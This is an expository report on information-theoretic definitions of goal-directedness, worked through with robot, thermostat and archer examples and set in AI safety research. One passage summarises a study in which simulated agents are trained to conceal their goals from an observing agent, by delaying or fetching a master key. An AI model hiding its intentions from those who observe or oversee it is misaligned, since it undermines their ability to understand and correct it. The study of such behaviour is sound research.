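# Formal definitions of goal-directedness based on whether behaviour depends on an internal goal only through future states

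## The problem and the tools needed to state it

Goal-directedness is the property of acting so as to bring about a particular outcome. A person who sets out for a shop, finds the road closed and takes another street has this property. Almost everyone would say that a stone rolling to the foot of a hill lacks it, although the stone also ends up in a definite place. Formal definitions of goal-directedness are meant to state this difference precisely enough to apply to cases where intuition is less helpful, such as a bacterium or a computer program.

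*The Principles of Psychology* (James, 1918; first published in 1890) compares iron filings with Romeo by whether they take a detour around an obstacle. Filings separated from a magnet by a card press against the card forever, whereas Romeo climbs a wall that separates him from Juliet. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". Physiologists of his time applied the same test to a headless frog, a case where intuition had little to offer. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot. When the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use its left, and some physiologists concluded that the wiping had been purposeful from the start.

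Reaching a fixed end by varying paths is not enough to make behaviour goal-directed, though. Psych Web's *Equifinality* gives the example of a marble dropped into a round-bottomed bowl. The marble settles at the lowest point from anywhere on the side, and it returns there if flicked. A ridge in the bowl would stop it, but a locked door also stops the shopper. The difference seems to be how many obstacles each can get past, and a definition based on this has to say how many and of what kind.

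A more general difficulty is that you can describe almost any behaviour as the pursuit of something. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They wanted to include a target-seeking torpedo and exclude a roulette wheel, a clock and a gun, and they conceded that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". They excluded the clock because its movement has no final condition, but its hands keep pace with the earth's rotation, and a determined interpreter could call that a goal.

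A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. For example, it might give 1 to a green lawn and 0 to a brown one. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because one can always be defined that rewards exactly that behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whose premises are that every behaviour maximises some utility function and that not every behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function cannot be what makes a system goal-directed. A useful definition has to exclude at least the stone and the twitching creature, using a rule that someone could apply to a new case.

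Many recent attempts to define goal-directedness come from agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that looks for exact mathematical accounts of what an agent is. Arguments about the dangers of advanced AI often begin with a system that pursues the wrong goal, and it is hard to tell which systems these arguments cover without an account of what it means to pursue a goal. The wiki entry *Goal-Directedness* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, describes the property as "in need of formalization". MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency using causal models, hope that understanding it better would let people evaluate whether a particular machine-learning model is dangerously agentic, and help them design systems that are not agentic at all.

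### Probability and information

A random variable is a quantity that can take different values with different probabilities. Mr Jones, a recurring example in the work of MacDermott and colleagues, has a garden sprinkler. His decision whether to water the garden is a random variable with two values, watering and not watering. A decision treated as random in this sense can still have causes.

Two variables X and Y are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other as they were. They are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if this holds once you already know Z:

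P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z), for all values that can occur together.

Schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to have larger vocabularies, because both grow with age. If knowing a child's shoe size doesn't help you predict vocabulary among children of the same age, then the two are conditionally independent given age. Philosophers also say that age "screens off" one from the other, a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces to Hans Reichenbach. The entry also warns about coarse variables. If you record age only as "under ten" or "ten and over", shoe size helps predict vocabulary again, because the children with bigger feet in each group tend to be older.

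Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. The formula is

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log₂ [ P(x,y) / (P(x) P(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. If a friend tosses a fair coin out of your sight and reports the result truthfully, the report gives you 1 bit about the toss. If she misreports one toss in ten at random, it gives you about 0.53 bits. To get the conditional version, I(X;Y|Z), work out the mutual information separately for each value of Z and take the average, weighted by how likely each value is. The result is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. Researchers can therefore use it to measure how far a system falls short of conditional independence.

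### Causal graphs, interventions and policies

Probabilities alone do not determine what causes what. A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows, in which an arrow means that changing the first variable can change the second. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, gives the example of an arrow from a sprinkler to the greenness of the grass. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. A variable's mechanism is the rule by which it gets its value from its causes. In this example, the mechanism for the grass is that it is certain to be green if the sprinkler is on and has a 30% chance of being green if the sprinkler is off.

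An intervention, do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and so replaces its usual mechanism. This differs from observing the variable. In the sprinkler example, the grass is green 51% of the time (30% with the sprinkler on, plus 30% of the remaining 70%). Seeing green grass therefore raises the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30% to 30/51, or about 59%. Painting the grass green is the intervention do(grass = green), and it leaves the probability at 30% because the paint doesn't affect the sprinkler.

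A policy is a rule, possibly random, that a system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. "On when it's dry, off when it rains" is a policy for the sprinkler. If Mr Jones cares only about green grass, and rain is enough to make it green, this policy is as good as any. Leaving the sprinkler on in all weather is just as good, since what he does in the rain makes no difference. Several policies can therefore be equally good for the same goal.

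Several goals can also lead to the same policy, which limits what an observer can learn about the goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures in bits how much the course of events reveals about a person's goal, and notes that a goal "reaches the trajectory only through the policy it induces". If a person has one of four equally likely goals, and the four lead to only two policies, identifying the goal takes two bits, but observing the person's behaviour provides at most one.

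You can read many conditional independences straight off a causal graph. There are three small shapes to know.

In a chain X → Z → Y, the middle variable screens off the ends from each other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a gas grill, the knob controls the gas, the gas feeds the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. The knob's position is evidence of how well done the meat is, but it adds no information once you know the height of the flame.

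A common cause, X ← Z → Y, behaves the same way. Age stands in this position between shoe size and vocabulary.

A common effect, X → Z ← Y, does the reverse. X and Y are independent, but learning Z can make each informative about the other. *Conditional Independence and d-Separation* gives the example of a wet-floor sign that a cafeteria puts out if it rains or if someone spills tea. Suppose rain and spills are independent and each happens on half of all days. On a day when the sign is out, the probability that it rained is 2/3, and it rises to 1 if you also learn that nobody spilled tea.

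The general rule for graphs of any size is called d-separation. *d-Separation Without Tears* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2000) introduces it as a way to make "connectedness" in a graph represent dependence between variables. A path between X and Y can follow arrows in either direction. It is blocked if you know the middle variable of a chain on the path, or a common cause on it. It is also blocked if it contains a common effect and you know neither the value of that effect nor that of anything downstream of it. If every path is blocked, X and Y are conditionally independent given what you know.

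The inference is much weaker in the other direction. Chains and common causes produce the same pattern of dependence and independence, so you cannot tell from the pattern which way the arrows point. Two variables can also be independent even though the graph does not require it, for instance when one affects the other by two routes and the effects exactly cancel.

### A thermostat

A thermostat is about the simplest system that people are willing to describe as having a goal, and three variables are enough to describe it:

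- G, the internal goal, is the set point on the dial.
- A, the action, is how long the heater runs over the next hour.
- S, the future state, is the temperature of the room at the end of that hour.

Someone can turn the thermostat's dial from 18 degrees to 21 without changing the rest of the device. The heater then runs for longer and the room ends up warmer, so the graph is a chain, G → A → S. On a freezing night, the same set point leads to more heating and, if the heater is powerful enough, about the same room temperature. Richard Kennaway, in a comment on Sourbut (2022), *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, uses this kind of adjustment to define goal-directed behaviour, in which an entity varies its actions as necessary to steer the world towards states where its observations take certain values.

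The thermostat is a convenient example partly because its goal is set on a dial. Many systems have no such setting. LessWrong's entry allows for "implicit" goal-directedness, in which a system has no internal representation of a goal but still follows a policy that brings its environment to a certain state. For such a system, it may be unclear what G is. S is also a choice, and for the thermostat it could have been next month's gas bill.

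Under a first proposal, which we can call the screening-off criterion, a system pursues an outcome if changing its goal G changes the future state S and if, once S is known, knowing G does not help predict the action A any further. The second condition is P(A | S, G) = P(A | S), or equivalently I(A;G|S) = 0.

The criterion requires S to screen off G from A, which is an odd condition to impose on the chain G → A → S. The chain guarantees instead that A screens off G from S. Once you know how long the heater ran, also knowing the set point doesn't help you predict the room's temperature. The arrow from G to A is direct, so conditioning can't block it. A graph that guaranteed the criterion would need an arrow from S back to G or A, but the temperature in an hour's time can't affect something happening now. If the criterion holds for a real thermostat, it must be because of the particular probabilities,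 that is, because of how the heating rule fits the room.

Other accounts define goal-directedness differently. On causal definitions, a system has a goal if it would act differently were its actions to have different consequences. As MacDermott and colleagues put it, "The consequences drive the behaviour". Measures built on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance count a system as goal-directed to the degree that one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) discusses a related account by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, who consider whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about hidden features of its surroundings. Accounts of optimisation as physical steering use no goal variable, and instead identify systems that move from many starting conditions towards a few end states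 and get back on course after a disturbance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness is not an objective property to be measured, and that a score for it indicates only how well some formal model fits the system.

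## The criterion: the future state makes action and goal independent

In symbols, the screening-off criterion has two parts:

I(A;G|S) = 0 and I(G;S) > 0.

The first part of the criterion requires the action and the goal to be conditionally independent given the future state, and the second requires the outcome to be related to the goal. Without the second part, many irrelevant variables would qualify as goals. For example, a thermostat's serial number would satisfy the first part because it has no effect on the heating, and so is independent of it whether or not you know the room's temperature.

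The criterion is meant to be about influence, but mutual information measures association. If householders turn the dial up in mild weather and down in cold weather, the set point and the room temperature will be correlated even when the heater is broken. If an experimenter instead sets G at random, any association between G and S must come from G's effect on S.

For any system at all, you can work out how likely an action is under a given goal by averaging over the outcomes:

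P(a|g) = Σₛ P(s|g) P(a|s,g).

If the criterion holds, you can drop g from the last factor:

P(a|g) = Σₛ P(s|g) P(a|s).

The system then behaves as if two clerks ran it. The first reads the goal and writes an outcome on a slip of paper. The second sees only the slip and chooses an action that leads to that outcome. The second clerk may have habits or toss coins, but knows nothing about the goal beyond what is on the slip. The goal therefore affects the choice of action only through the choice of outcome.

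### Four routes to two places

A delivery robot serves a library and a station, each with its own scenic path and fast road. A switch inside the robot selects the destination, and someone sets it by tossing a fair coin. The robot then chooses between the path and the road at random, with equal odds. G is the position of the switch, A is which of the four routes the robot takes, and S is where it ends up.

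If you see the robot's route, you learn the position of the switch, so I(A;G) = 1 bit. If you see only where the robot ends up, you learn the same thing, so I(G;S) = 1 bit. If you already know that the robot is at the library, it is equally likely to have come by the path or by the road, and looking at the switch doesn't change this. I(A;G|S) is therefore 0, and the robot meets the criterion.

A second switch could replace the robot's random choice between the path and the road. If someone sets this switch by a coin toss too, the goal has two bits. The route reveals both bits, but the destination reveals only one. Once you know that the robot is at the library, you can still use the second switch to work out which way it came, so I(A;G|S) is 1 bit and the robot fails the criterion.

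The table gives the same three quantities, in bits, for these robots and a few others.

| How the robot works | I(A;G) | I(G;S) | I(A;G\|S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch selects the destination; the robot picks path or road at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One switch selects the destination; the robot always takes the path to the library and the road to the station | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two switches select the destination and the kind of route | 2 | 1 | 1 |
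| As above, but the robot disobeys the second switch one time in ten | 1.53 | 1 | 0.53 |
| One switch selects the kind of route; the robot picks the destination at random | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The switch is disconnected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot that sometimes disobeys its second switch shows that a system can fail the criterion to different degrees. The disconnected switch satisfies the first part of the criterion but fails the second part.

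The robot with two switches is arguably no less goal-directed than the others, since a person who takes the scenic path to the library also wants something, namely a pleasant walk. The criterion can allow for this because it always concerns a particular S. Suppose S includes the mud on the robot's wheels, and only the scenic paths are muddy. Then the route can be inferred from S, and the robot with two switches passes. On this description, it pursues being at the library with muddy wheels. This allowance is dangerous, because if S records the action itself, every system satisfies the first part of the criterion.

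Researchers who train artificial agents to learn many skills face much the same choice. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, treats skill learning as maximising the mutual information between a goal and some part of the agent's trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through. If that part is a single state, the agent learns to reach particular states. If it is the whole trajectory, two skills that end in the same place can still count as different if they cross different areas on the way.

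Some of the zeros in the table are uninformative because they would occur whatever rule the robot used to choose its route. When a single switch selects the destination, the destination reveals the goal, so knowing the goal as well can't help you predict the route. The first part of the criterion can fail only when different goals can lead to the same outcome. Suppose the robot has four possible errands: returning a book, collecting a book, meeting a passenger and posting a letter. The first two take it to the library and the others to the station. If it picks its route at random on every errand, then I(A;G|S) = 0, and this result is informative because the robot might have taken the road for returns and the path for collections.

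### What the action reveals about the goal

In every row of the table, the last number is the first minus the second. This follows from a basic rule about information. What the action and the outcome together tell you about the goal is what the action tells you, plus whatever the outcome adds. You can also count it the other way round, starting with the outcome:

I(G;A,S) = I(A;G) + I(G;S|A),

I(G;A,S) = I(G;S) + I(A;G|S).

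Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

I(A;G|S) = I(A;G) − I(G;S) + I(G;S|A).

Now suppose that the goal affects the outcome only through the action, and that nothing else affects both the action and the outcome. The graph is then the plain chain G → A → S. In a chain, the middle variable screens off the ends, so I(G;S|A) = 0 and the last term disappears:

I(A;G|S) = I(A;G) − I(G;S).

Mutual information is never negative, so the outcome can't reveal more about the goal than the action does. This is the data-processing inequality. *The Telephone Theorem* explains it with the children's game in which each player whispers a message to the next. Information about the original message can be lost at each step but never gained. The robot's case has only two steps, from goal to action and from action to outcome.

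A system with this graph meets the first part of the criterion exactly when the inequality is an equality, which means the outcome reveals everything about the goal that the action does. If the robot meets the criterion, someone who follows it all the way learns no more about its errand than someone who sees only where it arrives.

The chain also makes it possible to say what the criterion requires of a policy. By Bayes' rule,

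P(a|s,g) = P(a|g) P(s|a) / P(s|g).

Take two actions, a and a′, that can both lead to s. Their odds, once you know s and g, are

P(a|s,g) / P(a′|s,g) = [P(a|g) / P(a′|g)] × [P(s|a) / P(s|a′)].

The goal appears only in the first bracket on the right. For the criterion to hold, that ratio has to be the same for every goal that can lead to s. A change of goal may therefore change how often the robot goes to the library, but it may not change how the robot divides its trips between the two ways of getting there. (In the example each route leads to one place for certain. Chance in the results of actions makes the condition much harder to meet.)

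Whether the criterion holds therefore doesn't depend on how often each goal occurs. If someone sets the robot's switch to "library" nine times in ten, the numbers of bits change, but I(A;G|S) stays at zero if it was zero before. The set of goals you count as possible does matter, because adding a goal that leads to the library by a different mix of routes would make I(A;G|S) greater than zero.

The criterion also doesn't require an agent to choose good means. A robot that travels to the library by way of the next town on every errand passes, and so does one that goes straight there. The criterion is therefore weaker than rational action, which requires an agent to pick suitable means to its ends. This seems reasonable for a definition of having a goal, since people often pursue goals clumsily, but it means that passing the test is no evidence of competence beyond the ability to make outcomes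 depend on goals.

The subtraction formula does not apply to the thermostat from the previous section. Suppose someone sets the dial to 18 or 21 degrees by a coin toss, and half of all evenings are mild and half cold. On a mild evening the heater must run for 10 minutes to reach 18 degrees and 20 minutes to reach 21. On a cold evening it needs 20 and 30 minutes respectively. A good thermostat runs the heater for the right time, so the room always reaches the set point.

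If you know only that the heater ran for 20 minutes, you can't tell whether the dial was at 18 on a cold evening or at 21 on a mild one. The heater runs for 20 minutes half the time, so I(A;G) is 0.5 bits. You can tell the set point from the room temperature, so I(G;S) is 1 bit. The outcome therefore gives more information about the goal than the action does, which would be impossible in the plain chain. It is possible here because the weather affects both the heating time and the temperature. The extra term I(G;S|A) is 0.5 bits, and the full formula gives I(A;G|S) = 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.

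So the thermostat meets the criterion as James's Romeo does, by varying its path to a fixed end. A heater on a timer would not meet it, because it can't adjust to the weather.

### Reading the arrows backwards

The robot with two switches has the graph G → A → S and fails the criterion, so the chain does not guarantee it. The graph that does is

G → S → A,

in which the future state lies between the goal and the action. Its probabilities are P(g) P(s|g) P(a|s), which describe exactly what the two clerks do. If a system meets the criterion, the statistics of its behaviour are those of a system in which the goal determines the future and the future determines what the system does now.

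The reversed graph is wrong as a claim about causes, and an intervention would show this. If you carry the robot to the station after its trip, you set S from outside. If the reversed graph were causally correct, this would change the route the robot took earlier, but it doesn't.

Even so, some researchers think this backwards order captures something real about agents. *Saving Time* (2021), an essay by Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, briefly defines agency with the phrase "agency is time travel". An agent chooses among its possible actions by modelling their consequences. Garrabrant argues that, in this sense, the consequence causes the action, although the action comes first in physical time.

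The essay then explains the apparent loop without literal time travel. An abstract model of the consequences comes before the choice of action, and the action comes before the actual consequences. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, Garrabrant describes the agent's model as "kind of an abstract version of the actual future". For example, a traveller thinks of being at the station, sets off, and later arrives. The thought matches the arrival in the respect the traveller cares about, though it leaves out nearly all the other details, such as who else is on the platform.

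This suggests a physical story in which the criterion would hold. Add a variable M for the outcome that the system's plan aims at, so that the graph is

G → M → A → S.

Suppose that the goal G affects the action A only through M, and that the plan always succeeds, so that the future state S has the same value as M. M screens off G from A because it is the middle of a chain. S then also screens off G from A, because it can stand in for M, which was inside the system before it acted.

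The argument doesn't work in reverse. The criterion is a condition on probabilities, and a system can satisfy it without computing anything about the future. For example, the robot with four errands could run on a plain list that gives, for each position of the switch, two routes to choose between at random. It would then contain no map and no representation of a library, but it would meet the criterion just as well. This is a serious fault in the definition if having a goal requires having a plan, but an advantage if the definition is meant to include simple devices and organisms, which may have no plans.

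Garrabrant sees a deeper problem with putting M and S in the same causal graph. When one variable is a coarse version of another, the arrow usually goes from the detailed variable to the coarse one. For example, the robot's exact position determines whether it is at the library. In the story about agents, however, the coarse variable has to come first. You could draw a path from the coarse variable to the detailed one, but then you could also add a second copy of the coarse variable after the detailed one. The two copies always agree, and Garrabrant asks what stops us from swapping them. For a system whose plans always succeed, M and S are two such copies. Observation alone can't show which of them the action depends on, which is why the reversed graph fits the data. Garrabrant concludes that causal graphs in the tradition of Judea Pearl are not ready to handle variables that are abstract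 versions of each other.

The reversed order also resembles the way people plan. Someone who needs to be in another city by noon works back from noon to a train, and from the train to a time for leaving the house. Someone who finds wet footprints in the hall similarly reasons back from an effect to its probable cause. A robotics technique called "planning as inference" treats both kinds of reasoning as the same calculation. Imperial College London's *complexity seminar information geometry of planning and inference* describes it as imagining that one has already achieved the goal and then inferring the most likely sequence of actions.

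The second clerk uses P(a|s), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to P(a) P(s|a). P(a) is the prior probability of each action, before an outcome is specified, and P(s|a) depends on how the world works. A system that uses its goal to select an outcome and then samples an action from P(a|s) will meet the criterion when actions have deterministic results, because it does not use the goal when sampling the action.

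The dependence on a prior can have odd effects. Suppose two roads lead to a village. The first has an unmarked junction where a walker who turns at random goes astray half the time, and the second has no junctions. If walkers start out equally often on each road and turn at random at the junction, two thirds of those who reach the village have come by the second road, so inferring the action from the outcome favours the second road by two to one. But a walker who knows which way to turn has no reason to avoid the first road.

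*Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) studies this problem in models that choose actions one at a time by conditioning on success. The resulting policy picks the action that would lead to success if the prior governed all later choices, but the conditioned policy will make those choices. The paper calls this mismatch incoherence and describes it as structural, meaning that more accurate predictions do not remove it.

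A system can also meet the criterion without choosing well if it prefers the second road for a bad reason. P(a|s) is the mix of actions by which this particular system reaches s, and the system has the same bad reason under every goal that takes it to the village.

### Conditioning on the present state

Earlier work used the expression I(A;G|S) with S as the present state. *What do You Want to do Today?* (van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, 2010) defines "relevant goal information" as the least information about its goal that an agent must use to act well. The paper writes this as I(G;Aₜ|Sₜ), where Sₜ is the state in which the agent chooses the action Aₜ. A value of zero means that the goal makes no difference to what the agent does in any given situation. The delivery robot always starts from the same place, so its present state gives no information about its destination, and the value is one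 bit. Conditioning on the destination reduces it to zero. An agent that pursues different goals from the same starting point must have a positive value when S is the present state, while the criterion requires a value of zero when S is the future state.

The interest of van Dijk and colleagues was in economy. Processing information costs energy: they cite estimates that the retina accounts for 10% of a resting blowfly's energy consumption, and the brain for 20% of a human's. They assumed that organisms therefore use no more information than they need, and they asked what behaviour would follow. Their method looks for the policy that minimises

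I(G;Aₜ|Sₜ) − β E[U],

where E[U] is the expected utility, which here measures how soon the agent reaches its goal, and β sets how much utility counts against saving information.

They tried this on a simulated agent in a grid of six rooms joined by doorways. The goal was equally likely to be any empty cell in the rooms, and the agent could move one cell north, east, south or west. It got a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, and the reward counted for less the longer it took. The agent reached close to 90% of the best possible performance with half the goal information needed for the best performance.

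The agent's need for goal information was high in the grid's central cells, where the goal could lie in any direction, and low in remote cells and next to walls, where the same move is best for most goals. It was often lower in doorways than in the cells around them, since only two moves are useful there. It peaked in front of doorways, sometimes several cells away, especially where the paths between different doorways cross. At these points the agent has to choose between rooms.

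van Dijk and colleagues also measured how much of the information that the agent used in each cell was new, in the sense that its earlier moves had not depended on it. Two cells could need about the same total and differ a good deal in this respect. The largest amounts of new information were at doorways and corners. On entering a room, the agent no longer needs to know which room the goal is in, and starts to need the goal's position within the room. A bee goes through a similar change when it arrives at a patch of flowers and has to choose among them. The authors used this to define a sub-goal: an agent has achieved one when a new part of the goal, which it had not taken into account before, starts to guide its actions.

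The policies that save goal information take the same action for as many goals as possible. This keeps the agent's options open, which would help if the goal changed on the way, and shows an observer as little as possible about where the agent is heading. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that delaying a decision can have drawbacks, as for a driver who turns at the last moment at high speed, and they assume that the rewards already reflect these drawbacks. Van Dijk's later thesis, *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (2013), describes behaviour that uses little goal information as "ritualised", and reports that an agent can to some extent use more information about its surroundings in place of information about its goal without doing any worse.

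The original method counts only the information used at the present step. van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, call it "inherently reactive". It misses policies in which a choice that needs more information now leads the agent into a part of the world where it will need much less. They proposed a version that accounts for later steps, but it was still meant to measure the agent's informational burden and did not use the future to screen off the goal.

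*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) trains agents to reveal or conceal their goals. It uses the same two expressions as the criterion, I(A;G|S) and I(S;G), but again S is the state the agent is in when it acts. A simulated agent, Alice, knows which of two corners of a 5-by-5 grid holds the reward. A second agent, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. During training, Alice's score is her reward plus β times one of the two quantities. A positive β favours moves that reveal the goal, and a negative β favours moves that conceal it.

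Both corners were at the top of the grid. When Strouse and colleagues used I(A;G|S) with a positive β, Alice's first move was usually sideways, towards the correct corner. With a negative β, she went straight up and turned only when she had to. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice concealed it than when she revealed it. In a second game, each agent had to pick up a key before entering one of two doors. Alice could take a key that fitted only the correct door, or go further for a master key that fitted both. When she was trained to conceal the goal, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. In those runs, Bob reached the door before her or at the same time in far fewer than half of the episodes, compared with nearly all when she took the shortest path.

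If S is the corner where Alice ends up, and she reliably reaches the correct one, the screening-off criterion can't distinguish the two kinds of Alice in the first game. The corner reveals her goal completely in both cases, so I(A;G|S) is zero whether she headed there at once or delayed. This is sensible for a definition of goal-directedness, since an agent that conceals its goal still has one. Relevant goal information measures how much the goal influences the action at each step, whereas the criterion tests whether the actions carry any information about the goal that the future state doesn't.

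The closest precedent comes from work on learning skills without rewards. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained simulated robots by giving them a random label Z at the start of each episode and a policy that depended on the label. Training maximised

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S),

where H(A|S) is the uncertainty about the action given the state. The first term rewards labels that make a difference to the states that the robot visits. The last term penalises labels that make a difference to the actions in some way that the states don't show. Eysenbach and colleagues wanted states rather than actions to distinguish the skills, because an outside observer can't see an action that has no effect on the environment. If a robot arm grips a cup and the cup doesn't move, nobody watching can tell how hard the arm is gripping.

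The first and last terms are the two parts of the criterion, with Z in place of G, treated as objectives that can be met by degrees. The added middle term favours skills that act as randomly as they can while remaining distinguishable. The delivery robot example shows its effect, with the destination as S and the switches as Z. The robot that picks its route at random scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits, the robot with one fixed route to each place scores 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 bit, and the robot with two switches scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The criterion does not distinguish between the first two robots, because it does not require a system to vary its means.

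In simulation, the method taught a two-legged model called the half cheetah to run forwards and backwards and to do flips, without any reward. In several standard tasks, one of the learned skills solved the task. It is less clear whether these skills are goals, because the label is an arbitrary number that training attaches to whatever states are easiest to tell apart.

S also has a different meaning here. Eysenbach and colleagues take it from every moment of the episode and condition each action on the state in which the agent takes it. An earlier method by Gregor and colleagues (2016), which they compare with their own, identified the skill from the final state alone, so it was closer to the criterion in this respect. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments, the agent started in a hallway leading to a large room, and the skills passed through the same hallway and separated only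 in the room. While the agent is in the hallway, little can be inferred from its current state about which skill it is using, but its final state could be enough to identify the skill completely.

None of these works offers its formula as a definition of goal-directedness, and no earlier work has been found that uses the screening-off criterion as one. The derivation here was developed for this report, but it uses only textbook facts about mutual information, so someone may well have made the same argument before.

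## Noise, reversed aims and changed circumstances

The delivery robot example assumes that each route leads to one place for certain, that the switch position marked "library" sends the robot to the library, and that the roads never change. Examples with an archer, a thermostat and a boat with swapped controls each drop one of these assumptions. The examples and their calculations are original to this report.

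### An archer in the wind

An archer faces two targets, left and right. A coin toss decides which one she should hit, and she always aims at it. The wind carries 10% of her arrows to the other target. G is the target she is trying to hit, A is the target she aims at, and S is the target the arrow hits.

Her aim reveals her goal exactly, so I(A;G) = 1 bit. Now suppose that you see an arrow in the left target. She aimed left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, so your remaining uncertainty about her aim, in bits, is

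0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469.

Once you know her goal, you know her aim for certain, and this uncertainty disappears. The same holds for the right target, so I(A;G|S) = 0.469 bits. The arrow provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the goal, so the subtraction formula for a plain chain also gives I(A;G|S) = 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits.

A perfect aimer therefore fails the criterion, but a clumsy archer who shoots indoors and aims at the wrong target one time in ten passes it. Her arrows always land where she aims, so the landing point shows her aim, and knowing her goal adds no further information about it. In the wind she fails too, but by only 0.21 bits, a smaller margin than the perfect aimer's.

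Even the slightest wind is enough to make the archer fail the criterion. The last section showed that, in a plain chain, changing the goal cannot alter the relative odds of two actions that can lead to the same outcome. If an arrow aimed at either target has any chance of hitting the other, both aims can lead to both targets. The odds of aiming left or right must then be the same under both goals, so the archer has to ignore her goal and fails the second part of the criterion. No system with a plain chain can pass when every action has some chance of leading to every outcome.

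A small tolerance would cover some failures caused by noise, such as the roughly 0.00002 bits from a wind that diverts one arrow in a million, but the failures are often much larger. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes a simulation of 50,000 random situations, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes. The simulated person's goal was one of those outcomes, and they always chose the action most likely to bring it about. Because the results of actions were partly random, the outcome left an average of 1.687 bits of uncertainty about which action the person had chosen. In a one-step chain like this, where the goal fixes the action, that uncertainty equals I(A;G|S), so the person would fail the criterion by that amount despite choosing as well as anyone could.

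A tolerance also can't distinguish bad luck from a goal that influences the choice of means. The robot that usually obeys its second switch failed by 0.53 bits, and an archer would fail by the same amount if wind diverted 12% of her arrows.

One possible repair is to look at what her aim made likely and disregard where the arrow happened to land. For each aim, P(S|do(A)) lists the probabilities of the outcomes that follow. Call this list Q. If she aims left, Q is 90% left and 10% right, and if she aims right it is the reverse. The repaired criterion is

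I(A;G|Q) = 0 and I(G;Q) > 0.

The archer passes. Q reveals her aim, so the goal adds no further information, and I(G;Q) is 1 bit. The results for the delivery robots don't change, because Q carries the same information as S when the outcome of every action is certain.

In effect, the repair groups actions that have the same outcome distribution. The goal may influence which group the system chooses from, but not which action it chooses within that group. But if every action has a different outcome distribution, each group contains only one action, so every system passes the first part of the criterion.

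This can easily happen by accident. Suppose the robot with two switches breaks down on 2% of its trips by the scenic path and 1% of its trips by road. The four routes now have four different outcome distributions, so I(A;G|Q) drops from 1 bit to 0 and the robot passes, even though it chooses its route the same way as before and the extra breakdowns may not matter to anyone. Under the original criterion, with "broken down" as a third value of S, the robot still fails by about 1.01 bits.

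Other measures have a similar weakness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* scores a system by how well its actions can be predicted by assuming that it pursues some utility function. The paper notes that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can depend on the actions themselves, and concludes that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

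To prevent trivial passes, you could treat two distributions as the same when they are close. You would then have to decide how close is close enough, and a series of small differences can connect two actions whose distributions are very different. You could instead compare actions by their expected utility, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* does. A perfect aimer then gets the full score despite the wind, because aiming at the correct target is still the best choice. But this needs a utility function, and the screening-off criterion was meant to work without one.

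The probabilities in Q should also depend on what the system can detect, which someone has to establish before applying the repaired test. Twenty minutes of heating brings the room to 18 degrees on a cold evening and 21 on a mild one. Averaged over the weather, Q gives each temperature an even chance, which isn't accurate for either kind of evening. Q should therefore be P(S|do(A), weather) for a thermostat that responds to the weather, but should average over the gusts for an archer who can't feel them.

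### A thermostat wired backwards

Suppose someone wires a thermostat's dial backwards, so that the room goes to 21 degrees when the dial is at 18, and to 18 when it is at 21. The device otherwise works perfectly, so at each setting it heats for as long as a correctly wired thermostat would at the other.

Swapping the settings changes none of the quantities in the formula, so I(A;G|S) is again 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0, and the miswired thermostat passes like a working one. No measure built from mutual information alone could distinguish the two, because mutual information depends on how reliably the values of two variables occur together, and renaming the values doesn't change that.

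*Goal Revelation* proves a general version of this. In one of its examples, a person has one of two goals, and an interface achieves that goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. The outcome gives an observer 0.9 bits of information about which goal the person had. If the interface is rewired so that each goal produces the other's result, the observer still gets 0.9 bits, but the person never achieves either goal.

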